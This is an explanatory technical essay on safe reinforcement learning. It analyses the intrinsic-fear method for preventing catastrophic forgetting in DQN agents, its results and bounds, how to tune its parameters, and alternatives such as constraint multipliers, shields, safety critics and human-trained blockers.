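If an action ends the episode, there is no next state to value, so the target is r − λ. On the Adventure Seeker slope, falling off the top gives a target of about 1 − 40 = −39. An ordinary DQN's target for the same fall is about 1, because the agent loses all later rewards but receives no penalty for the fall itself.

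If the fear radius is 5 and the fear model outputs 1 for all five states before a fall, the agent receives a penalty of 40 on entering each of them and another 40 for falling. The total is 240 before discounting, whereas the reward for any move on the slope is at most 1.

At the start of training, the fear model's outputs mean little, so the algorithm introduces the penalty gradually:

λ_t = min( λ, λ t / k_λ )

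where t is the number of moves so far and k_λ is the length of the phase-in. With λ at 40 and a phase-in of 1,000 moves, λ_t is 4 at move 100 and reaches 40 at move 1,000.

As printed in the 2018 version, however, the phase-in applies only to the penalty for dying, and the penalty for entering dangerous states has its full strength from the first move. If an untrained fear model outputs about 0.5 for every state, then at move 100 the agent loses 20 for every step it survives but only 4, once, for dying, so it would learn to die. Using λ_t for both penalties would reduce the penalty for each surviving step to 2 at that point, which would limit this effect until the fear model has learned something.

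### How near misses replace crashes

Intrinsic fear doesn't stop the DQN from forgetting. Transitions from the danger zone and from crashes still drop out of the replay buffer, and the agent may start to move back towards the edge.

For an ordinary DQN, a step from 0.94 to 0.95 is a good experience, since the player is higher up and hasn't fallen. Only a fall can correct the overestimate. An agent with intrinsic fear gets a large penalty for the same harmless step, because its fear model is still trained on earlier falls. It can therefore correct the overestimate without falling again. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a parent scolding a child for running around with a knife, so that the child learns to stop without having to stab anyone.

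For this to work, the agent has to spend some time in the danger zone before it reaches the catastrophe, and it has to correct its Q-values quickly enough. If the policy changed from safe to fatal in a single update and the danger zone were only a few steps wide, the agent could cross it and die before it replayed any of the new transitions.

### Results on Adventure Seeker

Adventure Seeker is the simplest of the test problems, and its dynamics allow the results to be checked with arithmetic. The player starts at a random position between 0.25 and 0.75. Each move is a step of 0.01 plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, so about one move in six goes in the wrong direction.

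Staying alive on this slope is easy. A player that moves right below 0.9 and left above it should fall less than once in ten million moves. A player that moves at random lasts about 1,250 moves on average from the middle of the slope, while one that always moves right falls after about 50. When the DQN collapses into always moving right, it falls much sooner than a random player would.

The DQN in this test had one hidden layer of 128 units. The agent with intrinsic fear used the same network, plus a fear model. Lipton and colleagues set the fear factor to 40 and the fear radius to 5, since the player needs only a few moves' notice to turn back. They phased in the penalty over 1,000 moves, fewer than in an average game played with random moves.

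In every run, the agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 games. After that, its games didn't end, so the researchers could no longer plot its reward per game. The ordinary DQN kept falling at a constant rate throughout training. If all 14 games ended in a fall, the danger list contained only about 70 states, so the fear model needed few examples here.

The method does well here partly because the slope suits it. A player at 0.8 has almost no chance of falling within five moves, even if it always moves right, so such states practically never appear on the danger list. A player at 0.95 that always moves right falls within five moves a little more than half the time, but one that turns around immediately and keeps moving left has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of falling. The states the fear model learns to penalize are therefore close to the edge but still easy to escape, and the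 agent gives up only a little reward by avoiding them.

### Results on Cart-Pole

In Cart-Pole, the agent observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, then pushes the cart left or right. It can fail in four ways, since the pole can fall to either side and the cart can run off either edge of the screen. An agent that has learned to avoid one of these failures well could still forget how to avoid another.

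In Cart-Pole, the reward is 1 for every step until the agent fails. Unlike the reward in Adventure Seeker, which draws the player towards the edge, this reward doesn't draw the agent towards failure, so a badly designed reward can't explain why the DQN keeps failing.

Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 20 for Cart-Pole, after runs with a shorter radius gave inconsistent results. With the longer radius, the agent with intrinsic fear far outperformed the ordinary DQN.

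### Results on the Atari games

The researchers tested the intrinsic-fear algorithm on three Atari games, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. In Seaquest, the player moves underwater, shoots fish for points, and has to surface for oxygen. The player loses one of three lives by touching a fish or running out of oxygen, and the researchers counted each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, a spaceship shoots asteroids and must avoid hitting them. In Freeway, a chicken tries to cross a busy road.

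Agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward than ordinary DQNs in all three games, with larger gains in Asteroids and Freeway than in Seaquest. But in Seaquest, they died about as often as the ordinary DQN. According to an intermediate version of the paper, the agents with fear seemed to have fewer catastrophes there early in training, then moved to a style of play that brought more points but also more catastrophes.

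Fear made the agent better at Seaquest but no safer, which is a poor result for a method designed to prevent catastrophes. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found policies that trade lives for points, and say that the interaction between the two signals needs more study.

The size of the penalty may explain part of it. With a fear factor of 0.5 and a radius of 5, the penalties for a death total at most about 5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 3. If the researchers limited each reward to 1, as Mnih and colleagues did for Atari games, that is no more than the reward for three fish, not counting the points the player might have scored with that life. Any style of play that earned four more fish per death would then more than make up for the penalty. This was not possible on Adventure Seeker, where the fear factor was 80 times larger.

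Seaquest may also violate the method's main assumption. The player scores by shooting fish that kill it on contact, so a good player probably comes within five steps of death fairly often. If so, the fear penalty applies to good play as well as bad, and a larger fear factor would have made the agent safer only by making it worse at the game.

In Freeway, the ordinary DQN never earned any reward over a few thousand games, because an agent that explores at random doesn't get the chicken across the road. The agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly, probably because fear gave it something to learn from before it had scored its first point. This is encouraging evidence that fear can speed up learning. It has no bearing on whether fear prevents an agent from repeating its mistakes, the problem that motivated the method, because the ordinary DQN never learned a good policy that it could forget.

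### Was forgetting the cause?

The results on the toy problems are consistent with forgetting. The DQN's early success on Adventure Seeker shows that its network could represent a nearly optimal policy.

Cart-Pole shows how forgetting could happen. With a discount of 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, a state from which the agent never fails is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If the replay buffer no longer contains any failures, every transition in it is consistent with a value of 100 for both actions in every state. Training on this buffer does not teach the network to rank one action above the other, even when the pole is about to fall. The agent's choices then depend on small errors in its estimates.

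The main evidence against a pure forgetting account is that sampling catastrophes more often didn't help the DQN. The dynamics of Adventure Seeker may explain why. Moving right is fatal about half the time at position 0.99, but only about 2% of the time at 0.97. In the middle of the slope, a single wrong move reduces a total value of about 83 by less than 1, if the player then climbs to 0.9 and stays there. At the edge, a wrong move loses about 90. A small network therefore has to represent tiny differences between the two actions over most of the slope and a huge difference over the last 0.02. Neural networks tend to smooth out such sudden drops. The player falls if the network underestimates the drop, but overcorrecting may distort the values elsewhere.

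Sampling falls more often gives the network more data about the drop without making the drop easier to represent. Intrinsic fear spreads the drop over roughly the last 0.05 of the slope, which makes it easier to fit. If this explanation is right, errors in value estimates caused much of the DQN's trouble, and some of it would have remained even with a perfect memory. The oversampling result isn't conclusive, because the researchers describe it only briefly and it could depend on how often they sampled the falls.

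The comparison also wasn't quite fair, because the agent with intrinsic fear received a penalty of 40 for each fall on Adventure Seeker and the ordinary DQN received none. Some of the improvement might therefore come from the penalty rather than the fear model. The 2018 version claims that large negative rewards don't solve the problem for DQNs, but it doesn't report results for a DQN with such a penalty. The published comparisons use a plain DQN and, in a later version, Expected SARSA, which values the next state by averaging over the agent's own choices, including random ones, instead of using only the best choice.

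A penalty for falling might not have been enough. The original reward on Adventure Seeker already makes falling a very bad choice. With a discount of 0.99, climbing from 0.5 to 0.9 and staying there is worth about 83, whereas always moving right is worth about 29. A penalty of 40 makes always moving right even worse, but the DQN was already acting suboptimally under the original reward. The penalty would also make the drop in value at the edge steeper, which could make it harder for the network to represent. And the network would stop training on the penalty once falls disappeared from the replay buffer.

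Some independent evidence comes from human-intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), in which a person, and later a neural network trained on that person's decisions, blocks an agent's catastrophic actions. Its developers compared a HIRL agent with one that received a large negative reward for each catastrophe but wasn't blocked. The penalized agent didn't reliably avoid catastrophes, and in Pong the developers attributed this to catastrophic forgetting. The HIRL agent caused no catastrophes in Pong.

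This supports the claim that a penalty alone can fail because of forgetting. It doesn't show that intrinsic fear would have succeeded, since HIRL blocks the action and intrinsic fear only makes it less attractive. It also doesn't show that a penalty would have failed on Adventure Seeker or Cart-Pole, which are much simpler than Pong.

Intrinsic fear differs from an ordinary DQN in its penalty for dying, its penalty for approaching danger, and its lasting record of past catastrophes. The published experiments add all three at once, so they can't show which one the agent needed. A few more runs on Adventure Seeker could separate their effects.

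| Agent | Result if forgetting is the main cause | Result if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN that loses 40 for each fall | Stops falling, then starts again once the falls have left its buffer | Stays safe if the only thing missing was a penalty; never becomes reliably safe if the drop is too steep for the network |
| Ordinary DQN that keeps every fall and the five moves before it, and replays them often | Stays safe | Keeps falling |
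| Intrinsic fear with a danger list that drops old states | Starts falling again once the early falls have left the list | Stays safe |
| Intrinsic fear without the penalty for dying | Stays safe | Falls more often if that penalty did most of the work |

A designer could also record how often the agent with intrinsic fear enters the danger zone after its last fall. If the DQN keeps forgetting and the fear model keeps correcting it, the agent should occasionally return to the zone and turn back. If the agent learned a stable policy early and kept it, those visits should become and stay rare. In that case, the fear model helped during the first few games by giving the network values that were easier to learn, and its long memory made little difference.

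Until someone runs these tests, the most likely explanation is that forgetting removes the evidence of danger, and the network then gets the sudden drop wrong because it has very little evidence to learn from. Both problems would be present on Adventure Seeker, and intrinsic fear addresses both. The tests would need little computation. A network with one input, 128 hidden units and two outputs has only 514 parameters, and an ordinary laptop could train hundreds of such networks.

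## Choosing the fear radius and the fear factor

A designer who uses intrinsic fear has to choose a fear radius, which sets how early the warning starts, and a fear factor, which sets how much reward the agent should give up to heed it. Neither has a value that works everywhere.

### How early the warning has to come

On Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues first tried a shorter radius, apparently 5. In some runs, the agent survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred failures, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for a typical DQN. Other runs went badly, and the fear model's outputs suggested why. The output there was above 0.5 for exactly the last five moves before a failure, when the agent could no longer recover. In the better runs, it was often between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent could tell mild danger from imminent danger. The researchers therefore lengthened the radius to 20 so that some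 states would appear on both the danger list and the safe list and receive these intermediate scores.

A step in the standard version of Cart-Pole lasts 0.02 seconds, so a radius of 5 gives 0.1 seconds of warning and a radius of 20 gives 0.4 seconds. The extra time probably matters most when the cart is heading for the edge of the screen. To brake without dropping the pole, the agent must first push the cart further towards the edge so that the pole leans the other way.

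*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses the concept of a viability kernel, the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. Once the agent leaves the kernel, failure is certain, even if it is still some steps away. If the fear radius covers only states outside the kernel, the agent can't escape from any state that triggers fear, so it never has a near miss. The penalty still lowers the value of earlier states, but only as a larger penalty for crashing would, and the agent has to crash again to collect new examples of it. The radius therefore has to be longer than the time between leaving the kernel and failing. In practice, Lipton and colleagues got better results with a wider radius than a worst-case analysis would suggest.

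### What too wide a radius does

Early in training, every Cart-Pole episode lasted fewer than 20 steps. With a fear radius of 20, all the states in those episodes go on the danger list and none go on the safe list, so the fear model learns to classify every state as dangerous. If its output is close to 1 everywhere, the agent's reward for each step it survives is about 1 − λ, where λ is the fear factor. When λ is above 1, this reward is negative, and the agent does best by failing as soon as possible.

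Lipton and colleagues found that training diverged because early episodes were too short to supply safe examples. They therefore phased in the fear factor over a million steps, compared with 1,000 on Adventure Seeker, to give episodes time to lengthen.

A wide radius can also cause a lasting loss of reward. On Adventure Seeker, an agent that always moves right climbs about 0.01 per move, so a radius of 5 marks roughly the positions above 0.95 as dangerous, and a radius of 20 marks those above 0.8. A strong enough penalty keeps the agent out of the marked positions. Since the reward equals the position, raising the radius from 5 to 20 would lower the reward by about 0.15 per move. It would add almost no safety, because the agent with a radius of 5 had already stopped falling.

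### How much reward fear can cost

Theorem 1 in the 2018 version of the intrinsic-fear paper bounds this loss of reward. Let ε be the share of time that an optimal policy for the original reward spends in danger states. The best policy under intrinsic fear then earns, on average, at most λε less per step than that optimal policy.

Because the fear model's output never exceeds 1, the fear penalty lowers the originally optimal policy's reward by at most λε per step. The best policy under intrinsic fear must have a penalized reward at least as high as that policy's. Its original reward is at least as high as its penalized reward, because the penalty only subtracts. Its original reward is therefore at most λε per step below that of the originally optimal policy.

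If the optimal policy never enters a danger state, ε is zero and fear does not reduce the reward. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1 per step. With λ at 40, the bound on this loss reaches 1 when ε is 2.5%, so any larger ε makes it uninformative.

The theorem also assumes that the fear model outputs zero outside the danger zone. Real classifiers give nonzero outputs there, and training on equal numbers of danger and safe states raises them. If danger states make up 2.5% of all states, a state with a true risk of 0.1% gets an output of about 0.038. With λ at 40, the penalty is 1.5, more than any reward on the slope. A more practical version of the bound replaces ε with the fear model's average output along the optimal policy's path. A designer who has a good policy to compare against can measure that average directly.

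Theorem 1 bounds only the reward lost and does not guarantee that the agent will be safe. The bound is tightest when λ is zero, which means the agent has no fear.

### Does Adventure Seeker meet the assumption?

Adventure Seeker rewards the player for staying near the edge, so its optimal policy violates the assumption that a good policy keeps well away from catastrophes.

A rough calculation with a discount factor of 0.99 puts the best place to turn back under the original reward at about 0.95. Turning back later earns slightly more per move but makes a fall more likely, and a fall loses the player about 95 in future reward. A player that follows this policy spends around 40% of its moves above 0.95, the region treated as dangerous when the fear radius is 5. The bound is therefore 40 × 0.4 = 16, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 1.

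The proof can still give a useful bound, because it works for any comparison policy, not just the optimal one. A player who turns back at 0.9 averages about 0.90 per move and is above 0.95 on fewer than one move in 5,000. If the fear model outputs zero below 0.95, the penalty lowers this player's average by less than 0.01. The best policy under intrinsic fear must therefore average at least 0.89, which is about 0.06 below the average of the player who turns back at 0.95.

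That player falls roughly once every 10,000 to 20,000 moves, whereas one who turns back at 0.9 almost never falls. Fear changes the optimal policy here, but many designers would give up 6% of the reward to avoid nearly all the falls.

### Errors in a learned fear model

Theorem 1 treats the fear model as given, while Theorem 2 allows for errors in a fear model the agent learned from N examples. Its bound depends on the model's VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For instance, a classifier that calls every position above some threshold dangerous has a VC dimension of 1. It can label a single position either way, but it can't call the lower of two positions dangerous and the higher one safe.

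In the proof, the bound on the fear model's average error is

3,200 × [ VC dimension + log(1/δ) ] / N

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. With a VC dimension of 1,000, this falls below 1 only after about 3.2 million examples. Since the fear model's output lies between 0 and 1, its error can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound says nothing before then. The agent on Adventure Seeker needed only about 70 danger states.

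The effect on the return is even larger, because an error in the fear model can affect every future step. The theorem multiplies the error by λ / (1 − γ), which is 4,000 when λ is 40 and γ is 0.99. The return can't exceed 100 if rewards are at most 1, so the theorem constrains the return only if the error bound is below 0.025, which takes at least 128 million examples.

Under the theorem, the agent can also plan with a lower discount factor than the one the designer uses to judge it. Lowering the agent's factor to 0.9 cuts the multiplier from 4,000 to 400, but the agent also gives less weight to later rewards. Lipton and colleagues prefer a lower discount factor when the fear model's error is large. They advise against lowering it to zero, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the error.

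As the fear model changes, so does the policy, and the agent starts to visit states that its earlier examples didn't cover. In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues add a term for the difference between the states that successive policies visit. This term doesn't depend on the number of examples, so more data won't reduce it. It shrinks only if the policy stabilizes.

Bounds that shrink in proportion to 1/N also usually require that some classifier in the family can label every example correctly. No classifier can do this if the same state appears on both lists, and the researchers chose a radius of 20 on Cart-Pole partly so that some states would appear on both. Theorem 2 is best read as a list of what makes a fear model unreliable (too few examples, too flexible a model, a large fear factor and a changing policy). A designer can't use it to calculate how many examples to collect.

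### Why a fear penalty can change the best policy

There is a way to add rewards that never changes which policies are optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 under the name potential-based shaping. As Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains, the designer gives every state a potential Φ(s), and the agent receives an extra reward of

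γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Potential works like height on a map. An agent that walks in a circle returns to the height it started from, so it can't profit by going round and round. Along any route, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the total depends only on where the agent starts and finishes.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) apply this to Cart-Pole, with a potential that falls as the pole tilts. The agent soon gets evidence that tilting is bad, without waiting for the value of a crash to spread back to earlier states. The optimal policy stays the same.

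Intrinsic fear subtracts λF(s′) when the agent enters a dangerous state and gives nothing back when it leaves, so the penalties add up along the route. According to the Brown University slides, any extra reward that isn't potential-based changes the optimal policy in some task. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that the original proof of this depends on an assumption about the environment's transitions. The result doesn't mean that fear changes the optimal policy in every task, and by Theorem 1 fear causes no loss of return if the optimal policy never goes near danger.

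A designer could make fear potential-based by setting Φ(s) to −λF(s), but that would remove much of its purpose. Wiewiora proved that, for an agent with a table of Q-values, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the table at different values. Fear would make the agent cautious at first, but its effect would fade as the agent learned from experience. If the designer had set too small a penalty for crashing, the agent would still learn to take the risk.

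Other methods also preserve the optimal policies but work poorly with fear penalties. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that subtracts all of an episode's intrinsic rewards at its last step. With fear, this would cancel all the agent's penalties at the moment it crashed. Another method fades the intrinsic reward to zero before training ends. This could work if the designer then freezes the policy, but an agent that keeps learning would lose the signal that corrects its forgetting.

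Forbes and colleagues' method adjusts the intrinsic reward only when that reward would change which action looks best according to the agent's estimates of the original reward. It improved on an ordinary exploration bonus in the game Montezuma's Revenge, while the older methods didn't. They didn't test it on fear, and it might cancel the fear penalty just when the agent needs it. An agent that has forgotten the cliff overestimates the value of the edge, so the penalty would change which action looks best and the method would remove it.

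### A choice between two routes

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a short route or a long one. The short route crosses three states where the fear model outputs 0.5. The long route crosses none but earns 2 less reward. Without discounting, a fear factor of λ subtracts 3 × 0.5 × λ = 1.5λ from the short route's total reward. The agent switches to the long route when 1.5λ exceeds 2, which happens when λ is greater than 4/3.

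With the fear factor of 0.5 from the Atari games, the penalty is 0.75 and the agent takes the short route. With the factor of 40 from Adventure Seeker, the penalty is 60, so the agent would take the long route even if it gave 59 less reward. Potential-based fear would never change the choice, because the agent would lose 0.5λ when it entered the first dangerous state, lose nothing as it moved between equally dangerous states, and regain 0.5λ when it left.

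Whether the agent should switch to the detour depends on the real risk of a crash. If danger states again make up 2.5% of the total, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a real risk of 1 in 40. The three states are next to each other, so their outputs probably refer to the same crash, and the total risk of the short route is also about 1 in 40. Giving up 2 in reward to take the detour is then worthwhile if a crash would lose more than 80. A fear factor of 4/3 therefore treats a crash on this route as a loss of 80, and a fear factor of 40 treats it as a loss of 2,400.

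The penalty also depends on how often the agent acts. If an engineer doubles a robot's control rate, the same stretch of road takes six steps instead of three, and the agent switches at a fear factor λ of 2/3. To keep the same behaviour, the engineer must double the fear radius and halve λ.

### How large a penalty needs to be

Several papers work out how large a penalty for failure itself has to be. Massiani and colleagues prove that, in systems without randomness, some finite penalty is always enough to make the optimal policy safe, and that a larger one doesn't harm that policy. This doesn't hold for the fear factor, because an agent on the short route is penalized for fear even if it always arrives safely, while a penalty for failure applies only when the agent fails.

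Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can still lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) tested different penalties in a small grid world with lava and found that small ones led to more failures, while large ones slowed learning.

They also give a simple example of too small a penalty. An agent that pays 1 per step can reach an unsafe state that ends the episode sooner than the goal does. If the penalty for the unsafe state is also 1, the optimal policy goes straight there. Once the penalty exceeds 2, the optimal policy heads for the goal. For tasks that end at a goal or a failure, their formula for a sufficient penalty is

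(R_max − R_min) × D / C

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards, D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, and C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. C is 1 in a fully predictable environment and falls towards 0 as chance takes over. Since D and C are hard to measure, Nangue Tasse and colleagues use the gap between the highest and lowest state values the agent has learned, which it can update during training.

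*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) compares the most an agent could earn after an unsafe action with the least it could earn by staying safe. If failure follows after at most H steps and then costs C on every later step, the safe action is better whenever

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are again the highest and lowest rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an H of 20, C has to exceed about 0.22 per step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 22. With an H of 5, a single penalty of about 5 is enough. The longer the agent can collect rewards before it fails, the larger the penalty has to be.

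### A tuning procedure

A designer should set the radius first, because a larger fear factor can't make up for a warning that comes too late. In a simulator, the designer can restart the agent 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps before past failures and let the best available policy try to recover. The radius should be a little larger than the smallest number of steps from which that policy nearly always recovers.

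If most early episodes are shorter than the fear radius, the designer should slowly phase in the penalties for danger and for dying, so that the safe list has time to fill up.

A reasonable starting point for the fear factor is the gap between the highest and lowest state values, divided by the radius plus one. The divisor is the number of times an agent can receive the penalty on its way to a crash. If the gap is 100, the fear factor is about 17 for a radius of 5 and about 5 for a radius of 20. The designer can then try halving or doubling it, and keep the smallest value that holds failures to an acceptable rate over several training runs. If the radius changes later, the fear factor has to be tuned again.

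During these runs, the designer should record failures and the original reward separately. An agent with too little fear crashes, but one with too much may do less, which is easy to mistake for success. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) changed the threshold at which their agent's fear response activated and got a range of behaviours that they compare to anxiety disorders.

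| Setting | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Fear radius | Fear jumps from near 0 to near 1 just before a crash, and the agent can't recover | Fear is high from the start of ordinary episodes |
| Fear factor | The fear model warns in good time, but the agent carries on and crashes | Crashes are rare, but the agent takes long detours or stops doing its task |
| Length of the phase-in | Episodes get shorter early in training | The agent keeps crashing as often as a plain DQN until the penalty takes effect |

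If the agent crashes often and also avoids safe states, the fear model is probably ranking states wrongly. Changing the fear factor won't fix that, so the designer should check the labels and collect more examples first.

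## Ways a danger estimate can act on behaviour

Intrinsic fear acts on an agent only by lowering the values it learns. A danger estimate can also limit how much danger the agent accepts on average, or block an action just before the agent takes it. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a single fear signal in all three ways.

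### Penalty, limit and override

Let F(s, a) be the estimated danger of taking action a in state s. A penalty, as in intrinsic fear, subtracts it from the Q-learning target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ F(s, a)

Here the designer fixes λ, the price of danger, in advance.

With a limit, the designer instead chooses F₀, the highest acceptable average danger. The agent then tries to maximize its return while keeping the average of F at or below F₀. Hu and colleagues combine the two aims into one objective, which in simplified form is

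return − λ (average F − F₀)

Here λ is a multiplier that changes during training. The usual update is

λ ← max [ 0, λ + η (average F − F₀) ]

where η is a small step size. When the agent accepts more danger than the limit allows, λ rises and danger becomes more expensive. When it accepts less, λ falls. The agent still pays a penalty for danger, but training finds the price.

An override leaves the values alone and changes the action:

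action taken = a, if F(s, a) ≤ τ

action taken = a safer substitute, otherwise

where τ is the threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) calls such a filter a shield and describes two places to put it. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while one placed after the agent replaces its chosen action only if that action is unsafe.

An override requires an estimate of an action's danger before the agent takes that action. Lipton and colleagues' fear model rates states, so an override can't use it to choose which action to block unless something else predicts the next state. A penalty doesn't require this prediction, because the agent calculates the penalty after observing the next state.

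The three methods also differ in speed. Once a danger estimator has learned about a new hazard, an override can change the agent's next move, but a penalty or a limit has no effect until the agent has updated its policy.

### One action under the three rules

Suppose an action earns 0.8 more than a completely safe alternative and has a danger of 0.3. With a penalty weight λ of 2, the penalized gain is 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2, so the agent always takes the action. An override that blocks any action with a danger above 0.25 would prevent it from doing so.

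With an average limit of 0.1, how often the agent can take the action depends on the danger of its other steps. If they have no danger, it can take the action on one step in three. If each has a danger of 0.05, it can take the action on only one step in five. If each has a danger of 0.1, it can't take the action at all.

The table compares four actions, assuming that the agent's other steps have no danger.

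| Gain in reward | Danger | Penalty, λ = 2 | Override at 0.25 | Average limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Takes it | Blocks it | Up to one step in three |
| 80 | 0.3 | Takes it | Blocks it | Up to one step in three |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | Declines it | Allows it | Up to one step in two |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | Takes it | Allows it | Every step |

If a danger estimate acts as a penalty on reward, a large enough reward can justify any danger. An override ignores reward, so it blocks an action whose estimated danger is too high, however large the reward, and allows one whose estimated danger is acceptable, even if the reward is small.

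The multiplier takes time to reach the right value. The agent in the first row stops taking the action once λ exceeds 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.67. Suppose λ starts at 2, η is 0.1, and the agent updates λ after every choice and adapts immediately. Each time it takes the action, its danger is 0.2 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.02. The agent takes the action 34 times before λ reaches 2.68. It then declines twice, which lowers λ to 2.66, takes the action once more, and repeats this cycle. Its long-run average danger is 0.1, as required, but each of the first 34 choices had three times the permitted danger.

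An agent can meet the limit and still behave badly. If F is a true probability of catastrophe, nine perfectly safe steps followed by one certain catastrophe also average 0.1. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same general objection, that limits on total cost don't directly prevent unsafe individual decisions. It proposes converting the overall budget into a limit for each state while the agent is running.

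Lowering the threshold F₀ helps only if the fear model is accurate at very low risks. A designer who can tolerate one catastrophe in a million steps needs an F₀ of 0.000001. A fear model trained on equal numbers of danger and safe states would give estimates above that even for ordinary safe states.

### A safety function and a backup policy

Engineers built overrides for learning agents well before intrinsic fear, and without emotional language. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues wanted an agent to learn to control industrial plants without damaging them. They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy starting from it can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition. A critical state still offers a way back to safety, but at least one action in it is fatal or could lead to a supercritical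 state.

Their method has two parts. The safety function estimates the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took an action and then followed a backup policy. The backup policy leads the agent back to familiar, safe states whenever it reaches an unknown one. An existing plant controller can serve as the backup if it is safe. Otherwise, the agent can learn one from

Q_min(s, a) = min over s′ of min [ r, max Q_min(s′, a′) ]

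This value is the worst single reward that could follow the action if the agent then makes the best choices it can. The rule resembles Malfaz and Salichs' use of the worst remembered outcome, but it doesn't add rewards, so later gains can't make up for one fatal step.

Hans and colleagues tested the method on a simplified gas turbine. More fuel produces more power, but it can also cause a "humming" in the combustion chamber that damages the turbine. At each step, the controller can change the fuel level by 0.05, and the humming then becomes

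h′ = max ( 2 f′ h, f′ / 5 )

where f′ is the new fuel level. Above a fuel level of 0.5, strong humming grows at every step. If the controller starts at 0.9 and reduces the fuel as fast as it can, it needs eight steps to reach 0.5. Over those steps, the humming is multiplied by 1.7, 1.6, 1.5 and so on down to 1.0, which makes it almost ten times as strong. A turbine can therefore be beyond rescue while its humming still seems mild.

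In one experiment, the backup policy was a simple rule that raised the fuel if it was at or below 0.4 and lowered it otherwise. In another, the agent learned its backup policy from 324 transitions supplied by a teacher. Neither agent caused a fatal transition while exploring. The agent with the learned backup explored less because its backup was worse at recovering, so the safety function ruled out actions too early. A weak backup policy can cause over-avoidance even if the danger estimates are accurate for that policy.

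The restriction didn't have to reduce final performance. With one learning method, the data from both experiments produced policies that earned an average reward of 1.166, the same as the optimal policy. However, the simulated turbine had only two state variables and no randomness, and Hans and colleagues left high-dimensional problems and errors in the safety function for later work.

### Safety critics

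Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, replaced the safety function with a neural network, which they call a safety critic. It learns from a signal I(s) that equals 1 if the agent has failed, for instance by falling over, and 0 otherwise:

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ_safe × expected Q_safe(s′, a′)

The agent learns this value much as it learns an ordinary Q-value, so a warning about a failure spreads back to earlier actions. The discount γ_safe serves the same purpose as a fear radius, but the warning fades gradually instead of stopping at a fixed distance. With γ_safe at 0.9, a certain failure 5 steps away gives a value of 0.59, and one 20 steps away gives 0.12. An override threshold of 0.25 would therefore block an action that leads to certain failure in 13 steps but allow one that leads to it in 14.

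The value also depends on what the agent does after the action. Data from a reckless agent early in training would therefore make careful actions look dangerous, the same bias that affects intrinsic fear's danger list. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid most of this bias by training the critic on new attempts in which the critic blocks dangerous actions. The value then estimates how dangerous an action is if the agent acts carefully afterwards, which is the estimate needed to decide whether to override the action.

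The agent first trains where failure is harmless, such as in a simulator. It then learns a new task while the critic, which no longer changes, blocks any action it rates above the danger threshold. Training also uses a self-adjusting multiplier to make the policy prefer safer actions, so the agent relies less on blocking.

The researchers tested this on simulated navigation, a four-legged robot and a five-fingered hand. They report substantially fewer falls, drops and other failures than with ordinary methods or earlier safe methods, and faster, more stable learning. Because the critic is fixed in the second phase, it can neither forget known dangers nor learn about new ones.

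The blocking rule gives zero probability to every action whose estimated danger is above the threshold, so if all the available actions are too dangerous, the agent has nothing left to choose. A designer could let the agent take the least dangerous action, or train a separate policy for such situations.

### Recovery policies and human-trained blockers

*Recovery RL* (2020) takes the second approach. Its task policy is trained only to earn reward, and a recovery policy takes over when the agent is likely to violate the safety rules. Before learning the task, the agent uses previously collected data to learn which areas are dangerous.

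The evaluation compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods that train one policy for both reward and safety, using either constraints or changes to the reward, so it roughly compares an override with a limit and a penalty. Recovery RL did better than the next best method in all six simulated tasks. It traded off violations and successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles. The advantage may come from separating the two goals, because a policy pursuing both may learn neither well.

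Saunders and colleagues (2017) developed a human-intervention method in which a blocker can learn from attempted catastrophes instead of actual ones, because a person can recognize a catastrophic action before the agent takes it. The method prevented every catastrophe in Pong, while an agent with only a penalty forgot the danger.

That forgetting is a reason to keep a blocker in place even after the agent seems safe. A perfect blocker keeps every catastrophe out of the agent's experience, so the agent may never learn that the blocked actions are dangerous. The designer can deduct reward for each blocked attempt, but the agent can forget those deductions once it stops making the attempts. If the blocker is still in place, a relapse leads to a small deduction instead of a real catastrophe, and the deduction teaches the agent to avoid the action again. The penalized agent in Pong had no blocker,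 so its failure is some evidence that a penalty can't permanently replace one.

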